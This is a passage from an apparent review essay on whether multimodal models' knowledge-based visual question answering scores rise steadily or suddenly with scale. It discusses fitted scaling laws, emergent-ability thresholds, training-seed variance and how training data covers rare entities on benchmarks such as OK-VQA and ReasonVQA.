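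The name "Knowledge" can mislead, because the group leaves out both OK-VQA and A-OKVQA. It consists of ScienceQA, MMMU, AI2D and MathVista, which mostly cover school science, university exams, labelled diagrams and mathematics with figures. Han and colleagues describe the General group as perception combined with commonsense, so it may be the closer match to a question about umbrellas or teddy bears. The similar curves for the two groups are encouraging for both kinds of question, but they do not show results on the benchmarks that most of the record scores come from.

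The models were also weak by current standards. The largest backbone in the grid took about 8 × 10²¹ operations to train, less than a tenth of what a 7-billion-parameter model needs for 2 trillion tokens. Han and colleagues later trained two 7-billion-parameter backbones on a trillion tokens each and gave them more visual training, but they scored only 28% and 29% on the Knowledge group. Random guessing on MMMU alone scores 23.9%. The steady rise on Knowledge therefore happened near the bottom of the score range, where even a large relative improvement in ability would raise the score by only a few points. It is reasonable to expect the rise to continue, but the grid does not show what happens between 30% and 80%.

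### A formula that predicts scores from text ability

Han and colleagues compared curves without fitting an equation to them. Li and colleagues fitted an equation, giving the most complete version of the steady view so far. They trained more than 150 multimodal models on 34 backbones from seven families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Falcon, with sizes from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. All used the same vision encoder, a small connector and the same image data, with about 5 million samples for training the connector and 12 million for the whole model. Since there was one recipe and only 34 backbones, the count of 150 probably includes several snapshots from each training run, which are less independent than separate models.

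Parameter count was a poor guide to training loss across model families. Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B are almost the same size, but their losses on image data clearly differed over training because the two backbones had been trained on different amounts and kinds of text. Li and colleagues therefore replaced size with a measure of the backbone's ability before it is trained on images. They tested each backbone on a large set of text benchmarks, narrowed the set to 40, and used principal component analysis, a standard way of condensing many related scores into a few numbers. Three numbers captured over 95% of the variation, and a weighted sum of them gives a single capability score, *S*.

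Their law for accuracy is

$$P = \hat{A}\,S + (B_0 - B_m S)\,\ln D + P_0$$

Here *P* is the model's average accuracy on multimodal benchmarks, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and *D* is the amount of multimodal training data in billions of tokens. *S* is the backbone's text ability, which is zero for a backbone with average text scores, negative for weaker ones and positive for stronger ones. *Â* is the transfer rate, or how much accuracy rises for each unit of *S*. *B*₀ is how quickly an average backbone gains from more multimodal data, and *B*ₘ is how much that rate drops as the backbone gets stronger. *P*₀ is a constant that includes effects such as the score from guessing.

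The trend is log-linear in both terms. The data term contains a logarithm, so each doubling of *D* adds the same number of points. The capability term has no logarithm, but Li and colleagues rely on a 2024 finding by Ruan and colleagues that, within a model family, such capability scores rise in line with the logarithm of training compute. A fixed gain in *S* therefore requires multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Because that factor differs between families, a single formula can cover several of them if it is based on *S*, but not if it is based on compute.

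An example shows how the parts work together. Li and colleagues also fitted the law separately to the General group of benchmarks, which includes A-OKVQA, and got *Â* = 0.322, *B*₀ = 0.01502 and *B*ₘ = 0.01056. Suppose *P*₀ is 0.55, which is an invented value, and compare a weak backbone (*S* = −0.3) with a strong one (*S* = 0.3). The weak one gains from data at a rate of 0.01502 + 0.3 × 0.01056 = 0.0182, and the strong one at a rate of 0.0119. With 12.5 billion tokens of multimodal data, ln *D* is 2.53, and the weak model's predicted accuracy is

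$$0.322 \times (-0.3) + 0.0182 \times 2.53 + 0.55 = 0.499$$

The table repeats the calculation for more data.

| Multimodal training data | Weak backbone (%) | Strong backbone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 billion tokens | 49.9 | 67.7 |
| 25 billion tokens | 51.2 | 68.5 |
| 50 billion tokens | 52.5 | 69.3 |

The first extra 12.5 billion tokens raise the weak model's score by 1.3 points. The next 1.3 points take 25 billion, and the 1.3 after that would take 50 billion. The strong model gains only 0.8 points per doubling, because it depended less on the image data to begin with, but it stays about 17 points ahead throughout. Under the formula, the weak model would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach 67.7% through data alone, about fifty times the total used for Qwen2.5-VL, a large commercial model. That prediction is too far outside the tested range to take literally, but it shows how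 much more the score depends on the language model than on the multimodal training under this law.

### How well the formula predicts

Across 32 of the backbones, the law's predictions missed the actual average accuracy by 1.3 points on average. That is a good fit for a formula with only six adjustable numbers, once the text scores have been reduced to three. Some text benchmarks track particular image benchmarks very closely, so Li and colleagues removed them to check whether the fit depended entirely on them. The average error barely changed. They also left out one family at a time, fitted the law to the rest, and predicted the missing family. Most predictions were close, with a few visible misses.

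The most impressive test used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B. Li and colleagues left both out of the fit, which included no other Qwen2.5 models. They describe the fitted models as having up to 8 billion parameters, although their list also includes a 10-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter one that uses only about 3 billion at a time. With the image data fixed at about 12.5 billion tokens, the prediction was off by 1.92 points for the base version and 0.70 for the tuned one. The average error over the whole of their training was 1.2 points. If multimodal ability had jumped somewhere between 10 and 72 billion parameters, the prediction should have been much too low.

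However, the formula used the 72-billion-parameter backbone's own text scores as well as results from the small models, and those text scores are available only after someone has trained the backbone. The test shows that accuracy on image questions rises smoothly with accuracy on text questions. If a larger language model improved suddenly on text, *S* would already include the jump, and the formula would carry it over to its predictions for the image benchmarks. A forecaster would still have to predict how good next year's language models will be at text.

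A more serious limitation for knowledge-based VQA is that *P* is an average over 35 benchmarks, with tasks ranging from reading documents to detecting hallucinated objects. The benchmarks include A-OKVQA but not OK-VQA. If A-OKVQA accuracy jumped by 20 points, the overall average would rise by less than 0.6 points, which is under half the law's typical error. In the separate fit to the 13 benchmarks in the General group, the same jump would raise the average by only 1.5 points, about as much as the typical error there. The results are strong evidence that broad multimodal ability grows smoothly, but quite weak evidence about any single benchmark.

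The fitted constants also vary a lot. The transfer rate is 0.246 for Qwen3 and 0.361 for Llama, so the same improvement in text ability has almost 50% more effect in Llama than in Qwen3. The separate fit for Llama rests on only four small backbones, and beyond their range it implies that more image data would make the model worse. With *B*₀ = 0.0028 and *B*ₘ = 0.0455, the data term turns negative for any backbone with *S* above about 0.06. Li and colleagues penalised negative rates during fitting, but this only prevents them for the models in the sample. The formula for all families together has no such problem anywhere near the tested range, so it is a better choice for forecasting than the family-specific versions.

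Finally, Li and colleagues held the vision encoder fixed and always added images after the language model had finished its text training. They present both as deliberate choices that leave room for later work. The view that scores rise steadily with scale does not cover what happens when a developer changes the encoder, the image resolution or the order of training.

### Smooth loss and what it leaves open

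A separate line of research predicts the training loss of multimodal models, with no benchmarks involved. Its starting point is the standard formula for text models,

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

in which *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and *E* the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. *A* and *B* are fitted constants, unrelated to those in the law for accuracy. The exponents α and β set how fast the loss falls. With α = 0.34, a common value for text, a model with ten times the parameters has 2.2 times less of the loss that comes from being too small.

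Different kinds of training data can help or hinder each other. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) modelled this by fitting a curve for each kind and adding terms for cooperation and competition. According to the summary of that work in Ma and Narayanan's *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), two kinds of data compete in small models, and the benefits outweigh the competition only once the model and the dataset are large enough. Shukor and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models on images and text and found that models which mix the two from the start do better at small sizes, but that the choice of architecture matters little at larger ones. Their exponents, 0.30 for parameters and 0.34 for data, are close to those for text alone.

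In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to text, images and audio. They fitted it to 268 training runs with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of three held-out runs, including a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on more data than any in the fit. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the actual values. The exception was the text loss of a finished text model that they trained further, mostly on images and audio. That loss rose sharply and never settled.

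They found that a second pass over the same images helps 63% as much as a pass over new ones, and a third pass only 23% as much. In the joint fit, text and images also appear to interfere with each other. But when Khandelwal and colleagues separated understanding images from generating them, text data helped with understanding, and almost all the interference came from generation. This agrees with Han and colleagues' result that more text alone improves answers about images.

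None of this guarantees that benchmark scores rise smoothly. Loss depends on the exact probability a model gives to the right answer, while accuracy usually depends only on whether that answer is the most probable one. Suppose four models of increasing size give the right answer, "cab", a probability of 10, 20, 30 and 40%, while the wrong answer, "bus", stays at 35%. The loss on "cab" falls steadily, from 2.3 to 1.6, 1.2 and 0.9, but the first three models answer "bus" and score nothing, and only the fourth gets full marks. Over a whole benchmark, accuracy still rises smoothly if the right answer overtakes the wrong one at different model sizes for different questions. It jumps if this happens for many questions at about the same size, and the loss doesn't predict which will happen.

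Loss can also fall without benchmark accuracy improving. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained models on fixed amounts of text and captioned images and varied only how long they waited before adding the images. In models with 300 million parameters, waiting until most of the text training was done cut the loss on captions from 1.15 to 1.05. Accuracy on MME, a general test of image understanding, rose from 67.0% to 68.8%, but accuracy on GQA, which has questions about everyday scenes, fell from 41.0% to 39.7%. Across all the schedules, caption loss did not consistently track accuracy. The later the images were added, the worse the models became at text. Liew and colleagues suggest that this cancelled out the gain on captions, since a model needs both skills to answer a question about an image.

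The same experiments support the steady view more when model size changes. With images included from the start, increasing the model from 300 million to 1 billion parameters lowered both text loss and caption loss, and accuracy rose by 3.6 points on MME and 0.3 on GQA. Liew and colleagues conclude that loss is a fair guide to benchmark scores only when it improves for both kinds of data. Both losses normally improve when developers scale up a single training recipe, but two sizes are too few to show whether scores rise smoothly.

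Ma and Narayanan found cases in which the loss itself is not smooth. In one task, the model sees one digit in an image, hears another in a recording, and must give the last digit of their sum. Neither input is useful alone. Loss stayed at the level of guessing until training included at least about 2,900 examples with both inputs, and then it dropped. They saw similar behaviour on NLVR2, where a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. About half the training runs did better than guessing once they had about 2,550 complete examples, and the rest needed more.

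There was no such threshold on VQA-v2, a later version of the standard VQA dataset. Ma and Narayanan estimate that only about 6% of what a model can learn there requires combining the image with the question, because so much can be learned from the question alone. OK-VQA was not among their tasks, and its questions may depend more on the combination, since in 2019 a model that read only the question scored just over half as much as the best system. But a threshold of a few thousand examples is far below the 17 million samples that Li and colleagues used for each model. Unless combining an image with outside knowledge takes thousands of times more examples than adding two digits, a model would pass such a threshold early in its multimodal training, and the scores of finished models would not show it.

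## The view that abilities appear suddenly

A threshold just beyond the largest model tested would ruin a forecast, though one that every finished model has already passed makes no difference. Some researchers think language models have many such thresholds. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) is the standard statement of this view. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, the score stays near chance up to a critical scale and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from the small models alone would predict no improvement.

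Arithmetic is one of the clearest examples given for this view. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improve sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² operations. The next smaller GPT-3 model has 6.7 billion parameters, so the jump came from roughly doubling the model's size. LaMDA, a family of Google models, did not make the same jump until about 68 billion parameters and five times the compute.

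MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, is closer to knowledge-based VQA. In the GPT-3 family and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla families, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but the largest versions, with 70 to 280 billion, did far better. Wei and colleagues suggest that answering questions across so many subjects may require a minimum model size, at least for models that can't look things up. Gopher and Chinchilla improved most in the humanities and social sciences, and least in science and mathematics.

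The MMLU result is weaker evidence of a jump than the arithmetic one, because the models differ so much in size. Chinchilla goes from 7 to 70 billion parameters with no model in between, and the larger model used 66 times the compute. Gopher goes from 7 to 280 billion. The scores must have started to rise somewhere in those gaps, but they could have risen quite gradually from 8 billion parameters.

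The model size at which an ability appears also varies, so a critical size found in one model family is a poor guide to the next. On 14 text tasks, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Fine-tuning on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers later made it work with 11 billion.

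Wei and colleagues do not claim that visual question answering is emergent. They mention Flamingo's records on six VQA benchmarks only to show how far general-purpose models had come. They write that such abilities are not necessarily emergent, because they have "smooth, predictable scaling curves".

### Measuring how sudden a rise is

Many of the examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 text tasks contributed by researchers. Its creators proposed two measures of a curve's shape, "linearity" and "breakthroughness", which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, also use. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the scores from the smallest model to the largest, then

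$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}} \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

Here *I* is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the model with the highest score is smaller than the model with the lowest. One huge step raises the mean of the squared steps a lot but hardly affects their median, so it lowers linearity and raises breakthroughness.

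If five models score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, every step is 10 points and *I* is 40, so linearity and breakthroughness both equal 4. If the scores are instead 25, 26, 27, 28 and 65%, *I* is still 40, but linearity falls to 2.2 and breakthroughness rises to 40.

Neither measure helps with the OK-VQA results for Flamingo or PaliGemma 2. Each has three model sizes and so only two steps between them, and because the median of two numbers is their mean, the two measures are always equal. The formulas also ignore the distance between model sizes, so a rise across a 66-fold gap in compute counts as one step, just as a rise across a doubling does.

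The BIG-bench paper reported that performance tended to improve gradually on tasks that rely heavily on knowledge or memorisation. Sudden improvements were more common on tasks with several steps or components, or with brittle scoring. That would suggest steady gains on questions that need a single fact, like the one about the teddy bear, and sudden gains on questions that need a chain of reasoning.

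Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by how performance changed with scale, and two of them classified the curves by hand. Their lists contain 58 smooth tasks, 67 emergent ones and 45 on which no model beat guessing. General knowledge and questions based on Wikidata improved smoothly, but knowledge of Hinduism, physical intuition and a test of social commonsense were all emergent. Social reasoning and emotional understanding were among the topics with the highest share of emergent tasks. This matters for A-OKVQA, where commonsense about human behaviour is one of the most frequent requirements. Wei and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which types of task were emergent, so the kind of knowledge a question needs only weakly predicts the shape of its curve.

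### PaLM-E's largest model

The strongest multimodal case for sudden gains is PaLM-E, the Google model that set the OK-VQA record in March 2023. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) joined vision encoders to PaLM language models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and trained the results on images, text and robot tasks. They describe the largest version, with 562 billion parameters in total, as having emergent abilities. These include multimodal chain-of-thought reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering a question about an image, and reasoning over several images despite having trained on only one at a time.

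Some of their examples are knowledge-based visual questions. When asked how many championship rings the basketball player on the left of a photograph had won, the model first wrote that the player was Kobe Bryant, then that Bryant had won five. In another example, it read a no-entry sign with an exception for bicycles and concluded that a cyclist could use the street.

These demonstrations come only from the largest model, and Driess and colleagues give no success rate, so a reader cannot tell whether the 12-billion-parameter version would have failed. It plausibly would have, since Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA needed about 100 billion parameters before writing out the steps beat answering directly. But in that case, PaLM-E may have inherited the ability from its text-only backbone, and the multimodal training may only have given it images to work on.

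The measured results cover language and OK-VQA. Multimodal training made the backbone worse at writing text, but far less so in larger models. The table gives the average relative loss across four language-generation tests and the scores on one of them, TriviaQA, a text-only quiz. Dashes mark results that the paper does not give.

| PaLM-E parameters | Language generation lost (%) | TriviaQA (%) | OK-VQA, general model (%) | OK-VQA, fine-tuned (%) |
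|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 87.3 | 10.1 | 55.5 | 60.1 |
| 66 billion | – | – | – | 62.9 |
| 84 billion | 61.6 | 31.8 | – | 63.3 |
| 562 billion | 3.9 | 74.6 | 66.1 | – |

The language results improve faster as the models get larger. The 12-billion model kept 12.7% of its backbone's performance, and the 84-billion model kept 38.4%. A straight line through those two points on a logarithmic axis predicts about 64% for the largest model, but it kept 96.1%, so the extrapolation is seriously wrong, by more than 30 points. The rise between the two smaller models was also substantial, so the curve accelerates rather than staying flat and then jumping.

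A model doesn't need to be large to avoid the damage, either. When Driess and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only the parts that feed images into it, the language scores stayed the same as PaLM's at every size. The OK-VQA score was lower, however, at 51.5% for the frozen 12-billion-parameter model compared with 55.5% for the unfrozen one. Size made the models more resistant to damage from one training method rather than giving them a new ability.

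The OK-VQA scores behave much more calmly. From the smallest general model to the largest, the score rose by 10.6 points over a 47-fold increase in parameters, or about 6.3 points per tenfold. Flamingo gained 6.6 per tenfold without solved examples. Over the same range TriviaQA rose by more than 64 points, so even a dramatic recovery in text answers came with only a modest gain on questions about images. (Part of the small model's TriviaQA loss may be a matter of answer format. Its score also collapsed, from 57.8% to 1.4%, on a test of completing the last word of a passage, which needs little outside knowledge.)

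The fine-tuned versions also suggest a steady trend. Their scores rose 3.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters between 12 and 84 billion, and extending that line gives 66.4% at 562 billion. Nobody published a fine-tuned score for the largest model. If fine-tuning added the same 4.6 points as it did for the smallest, the score would be 70.7%, about four points above the line, which would be a mild acceleration at most. The general model also differs less from the fine-tuned ones than its name implies, since 0.5% of its training mix was OK-VQA data.

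The size of the vision encoder seems to have mattered little. Judging by their total parameter counts, the 66- and 84-billion versions share the 62-billion backbone and differ in their encoders, which have 4 and 22 billion parameters. The larger encoder added 0.4 points on OK-VQA.

### Thresholds in loss instead of size

Later work kept the idea of a threshold but moved it from model size to training loss. An early example is *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), which compares 12 BIG-bench tasks on which scores rose gradually with six breakthrough tasks. Scores on those six rose steeply once the models' perplexity on held-out text fell below 8, equivalent to a loss of about 2.1.

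Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They followed three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, through 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of training and tested a snapshot about every 43 billion tokens. Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores on 12 benchmarks.

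On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. "Sudden" therefore describes only the start of the improvement. These results are much better evidence of a real threshold than the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla, because there were so many snapshots that a gradual rise before that point would have been visible. Du and colleagues found the same threshold on MMLU and the Chinese exam benchmark with scoring that gives partial credit based on the probabilities a model assigns to the answers, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain it.

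They redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. If η is the threshold, performance above guessing is

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *L* is the loss and *f* rises as *L* falls.

A loss threshold does not correspond to a fixed parameter count, because there are several ways to lower the loss. If the threshold is 2.2 and the lowest possible loss is 1.7, too few parameters and too little data can together add at most 0.5. If limited data adds 0.3, limited size can add at most 0.2. If more data cuts its share to 0.1, limited size can add 0.4, and at the usual exponent of 0.34, a model about one-eighth the size is big enough. As a real example, Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU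 with less compute, thanks to more training tokens and better data filtering.

The loss threshold of 2.2 is of limited use for forecasting. Loss depends on the text collection and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so the figure applies only to models trained like these. The threshold also became visible only after some models had crossed it. Du and colleagues add that larger models may not have any new thresholds.

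The split between the two groups of benchmarks favors the view that OK-VQA scores improve steadily. TriviaQA, where the model writes a short factual answer from memory, is probably the nearest text equivalent to OK-VQA's direct answers. HellaSwag, which asks what is likely to happen next, tests commonsense. Both improved smoothly from the start. MMLU is more like MMMU, so a threshold is more likely on MMMU's university-level image questions. Du and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to difficulty rather than format, because RACE, a reading test that is multiple-choice like MMLU, also improved smoothly.

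### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Most scaling curves use one training run per model size, so a jump may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times on the same addition task, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models able to add numbers longer than those in training, others unable to, and few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. But a curve with one run per size could jump if a failed run was followed by a successful one at the next size, or look smooth if all its runs came from the same cluster.

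They found something similar on MMLU. They took Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs fell into two clusters. In one, accuracy was near 0% because the model had not learned to produce a valid option. In the other, accuracy was at or above 25%, the level of guessing. The larger model reached at least about 25% in every run. The jump came mostly from learning the answer format, since fully recovering the models' original knowledge would have needed more and better data.

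The experiment only imitates independent pretraining, because most of each network kept its trained values, but it does show why repeated runs matter. Each PaliGemma 2 score is based on five fine-tuning runs, so it is unlikely to reflect one lucky run. But Steiner and colleagues did not repeat the pretraining, which takes far more compute.

### A threshold in vision-language training

A clear threshold does appear in the training of vision encoders. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, studied when CLIP models learn to read words inside images. They made 3,000 sets, each with a caption, an ordinary picture that fits it, and an image of the written caption. They counted a model as able to read if it matched the image of the caption to the right text.

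Researchers trained one CLIP design on 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion image-text pairs and tested 32 evenly spaced snapshots from each run. Recognition of ordinary objects improved steadily from early on. Accuracy at reading text in images stayed close to chance until about 200 million pairs in all three runs, then rose abruptly, eventually to more than 70%. The training images probably contained plenty of written text from the beginning, so the rise is unlikely to have been caused by suitable data arriving late. In the shortest run the snapshots were only 8 million pairs apart, so a slow rise between them is unlikely.

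Park and colleagues then tested 114 public CLIP models with various designs and training sets. Models of every type began to read once they reached about 40% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, so the result is not specific to one training run. Understanding the written words, tested by matching an image of a caption to the picture it describes, started later and improved slowly, to only about 10%, or 20% in a larger model. Park and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent reading is simple pattern matching.

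For knowledge-based VQA, this kind of threshold could affect questions that depend on a shop sign or a label. It would matter more for MMMU's charts and diagrams than for everyday COCO photographs. But a multimodal model whose encoder was trained on a billion images is well past both this threshold and the few thousand examples that Ma and Narayanan's tasks required. Park and colleagues tested matching rather than question answering, so the size of any effect on VQA scores is unknown.

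Reasoning about images can appear without a delay. *Open Vision Reasoner* (2025) tracks a behaviour called visual reflection in a model's written reasoning, using GPT-4o as the judge. The behaviour was already frequent at the start of the first stage of reasoning training, and its frequency fluctuated afterwards. It may have carried over from text, so an earlier threshold in pretraining is still possible. But the result weakens the case for taking PaLM-E's demonstrations as evidence that such reasoning needs 562 billion parameters.

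### Whether knowledge-based VQA scores have jumped

No model family with published OK-VQA scores at several sizes has scores that stay flat near the floor and then jump. The table gives each family's smallest model and the largest rise between neighbouring sizes.

| Family and setting | Smallest model | Its OK-VQA score (%) | Largest rise between neighbouring sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo, no solved examples | 3 billion | 41.2 | 5.9 points |
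| Flamingo, four examples | 3 billion | 43.3 | 8.1 points |
| PaLM-E, general model | 12 billion | 55.5 | 10.6 points |
| PaLM-E, fine-tuned | 12 billion | 60.1 | 2.8 points |
| PaliGemma 2, fine-tuned, lower resolution | 3 billion | 64.2 | 3.8 points |

All of these curves start far above the floor, which is close to zero. The largest rise in the table, 10.6 points, also spans the widest gap in size. Frozen scored near the floor, but PICa's much higher scores came from a different design, so the two do not form a curve.

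A jump below 3 billion parameters would be of theoretical interest but little use to forecasters, since current models are much larger. The overall score could also hide jumps on particular kinds of question. Judging by the results for text, such jumps are most likely on exam-style questions and long chains of reasoning, and OK-VQA contains few of either. The case for sudden gains on OK-VQA rests on analogy with other tasks, while the published scores by model size favour steady gains.

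## The view that gains depend on what the training data cover

Some researchers think that a larger model or dataset improves an answer only if the training data contain the knowledge the question needs, since extra parameters cannot store a fact missing from those data. The steady gains on OK-VQA come from questions about everyday scenes and may not extend to less familiar subjects.

If this view is right, gains should be uneven. Models should do well on umbrellas and teddy bears, which appear all over the web, and badly on a particular parish church. Models trained on two datasets of the same size should also score differently if one dataset covers more of the knowledge needed to answer the questions. Progress on some subjects could even stop or reverse if developers keep adding unrelated data.

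This view is compatible with a smooth rise in the average score. It differs from the steady view on whether a trend on one kind of question carries over to another, and whether more data of the same kind will continue the trend.

### Why rare facts take so much data

A few things appear on the web constantly, while most, known as the long tail, hardly ever appear. Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answer a factual question more accurately when more training documents contain the relevant fact. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) found a similar pattern for visual concepts in models trained on images and text. Each further gain of the same size in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by a fixed factor.

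An invented example shows what this implies. Suppose that a model's accuracy on a fact, in per cent, is

$$\text{accuracy} = 20 \times \log_{10}(f \times D)$$

where *D* is the number of captioned images in the training data and *f* is the share of them that contain the fact. Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 100. Say that one image in 100,000 links the teddy bear to Roosevelt, and one in 100 million names the architect of a small church. A dataset of a billion images then contains the Roosevelt link 10,000 times and the architect's name ten times, which gives accuracies of 80% and 20%.

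Ten times as much data of the same kind would raise the score on the architect to 40%. Reaching 80% would take a thousand times as much, or a trillion images. A developer could also reach 80% by adding 9,990 captions that name the architect, which would enlarge the dataset by 0.001%. But those captions would help with only one church, and the developer would have to know in advance which churches people will ask about.

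Under this formula, tenfold more data adds 20 points for common and rare facts alike, as long as the score is between 0 and 100. For rarer facts, the rise starts at a larger dataset size. The score for a fact that occurs once in 10 billion images stays at zero until the dataset grows past 10 billion images. A benchmark of very rare facts could therefore stay flat for a long time and then start to rise, even though the way the model learns hasn't changed.

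### Scores on rare entities

Several benchmarks test knowledge of entities, meaning particular named things such as a landmark, person, brand or species. Models score much lower on these benchmarks than on OK-VQA. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scores about 50 points lower on InfoSeek and Encyclopedic VQA, though the scoring rules may differ.

In *ReasonVQA*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by marking both kinds of question the same way. They generated 4.2 million questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and attached them to photographs of everyday scenes and landmarks. A typical question requires the model to name the designer of a skyscraper or the capital of the country where a church stands. They tested 13 models, without giving them solved examples, on a sample of these questions and on OK-VQA. The table shows six of the models.

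| Model | ReasonVQA (%) | OK-VQA (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46.4 | 45.9 | −0.5 |
| LLaVA-OV | 50.5 | 66.9 | 16.4 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 40.0 | 63.6 | 23.6 |
| PaliGemma 2 Mix | 43.7 | 86.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 59.3 | 84.9 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 71.8 | 9.0 |

The 13 models averaged about 45% on ReasonVQA and 63% on OK-VQA. Only BLIP-2, one of the oldest, did slightly better on ReasonVQA than on OK-VQA. Between BLIP-2 and Qwen2.5-VL, scores rose by 39 points on OK-VQA but by only 13 on ReasonVQA. The coverage view predicts this kind of uneven progress.

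The two PaliGemma models are a clearer case. PaliGemma 2 Mix, a version tuned to follow instructions, scored 23 points higher than PaliGemma 2 on OK-VQA but less than 4 points higher on ReasonVQA. Tuning can teach a model how to answer, and perhaps some everyday facts, but it evidently added little knowledge of buildings and their architects. If the tuning data included OK-VQA's training questions, that would explain much of the difference.

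These scores are not comparable with soft accuracy. Tran and colleagues used a small language model to measure how close each answer was in meaning to the reference answer. A wrong but similar answer can earn some credit, so the models probably answer fewer questions correctly than the ReasonVQA column suggests.

Fine-tuning on ReasonVQA's training questions raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 Mix from 40.1% to 66.8%, slightly above the 65.6% that the 10-billion version scored without fine-tuning. This may not show that the right data made up for a threefold difference in size, because the paper elsewhere gives 65.6% as PaliGemma 2 Mix's multiple-choice score, so the comparison may mix two formats. The training and test questions also come from the same templates and have similar distributions of answers, so some of the gain must come from learning which answers are likely.

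In *WikiVQABench* (Shbita, Li and Gentile, 2026), fifteen models with 256 million to 90 billion parameters scored from 24.7% to 75.6%. The questions have four options, so the weakest model did no better than guessing. One question shows a ruined temple and asks which of four Lebanese cities it is in. The models differ widely in this kind of knowledge, but they come from many families, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of size. The benchmark has only 344 images, so a score near 75% is uncertain by roughly 5 points either way.

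Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) report scores for two sizes of Qwen3.5 model in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*. The models had to name the entity in each image from WorldVQA, ViQuAE and SimpleVQA. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built SimpleVQA from short factual questions whose answers do not change over time. Each score below is an average over eight attempts.

| Naming the entity | WorldVQA (%) | SimpleVQA (%) | ViQuAE (%) |
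|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 17.5 | 43.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 20.5 | 44.6 | 41.6 |
| Points per tenfold increase in size | 8.5 | 2.8 | 14.2 |

Size helped on all three, and on two of them it helped more than the 6 or 7 points per tenfold increase in size that Flamingo and PaLM-E gained on OK-VQA without solved examples. The scores therefore don't support the strongest version of the coverage view, in which size does nothing for rare entities. They fit the invented formula better, since rare and common facts can improve at similar rates from very different starting points. At 8.5 points per tenfold increase, a Qwen3.5 model would need about 26 trillion parameters to reach 50% on WorldVQA. That estimate extends a line through two neighbouring sizes, which is far too little evidence for a forecast, but it shows how far these models are from knowing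 most of what WorldVQA tests.

### Missing facts and missed recognition

Min and colleagues also examined whether models fail on rare entities because they lack the fact or because they don't recognise what the image shows. They put 1,257 ViQuAE questions about the entity in an image to four models with 9 to 30 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before they answer. They then used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to judge from the reasoning behind each wrong answer whether the tested model had mistaken the entity for another.

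On average, 76.3% of the errors involved such a mistake. When Min and colleagues replaced the image with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly, so supplying the name would fix roughly 65% of all the errors. In most cases the model already had the fact and only failed to connect it to the image.

For visual questions, coverage has to include labelled images as well as text. A model can be trained on hundreds of documents about a church and still fail to answer a question about it if the training data include few labelled photographs of the building. Adding captioned photographs of churches might help a lot with that question, whereas more text would help little. The rate of improvement on OK-VQA may also be a poor guide to performance on rare entities, because almost any model can recognise the common objects in its images, such as teddy bears.

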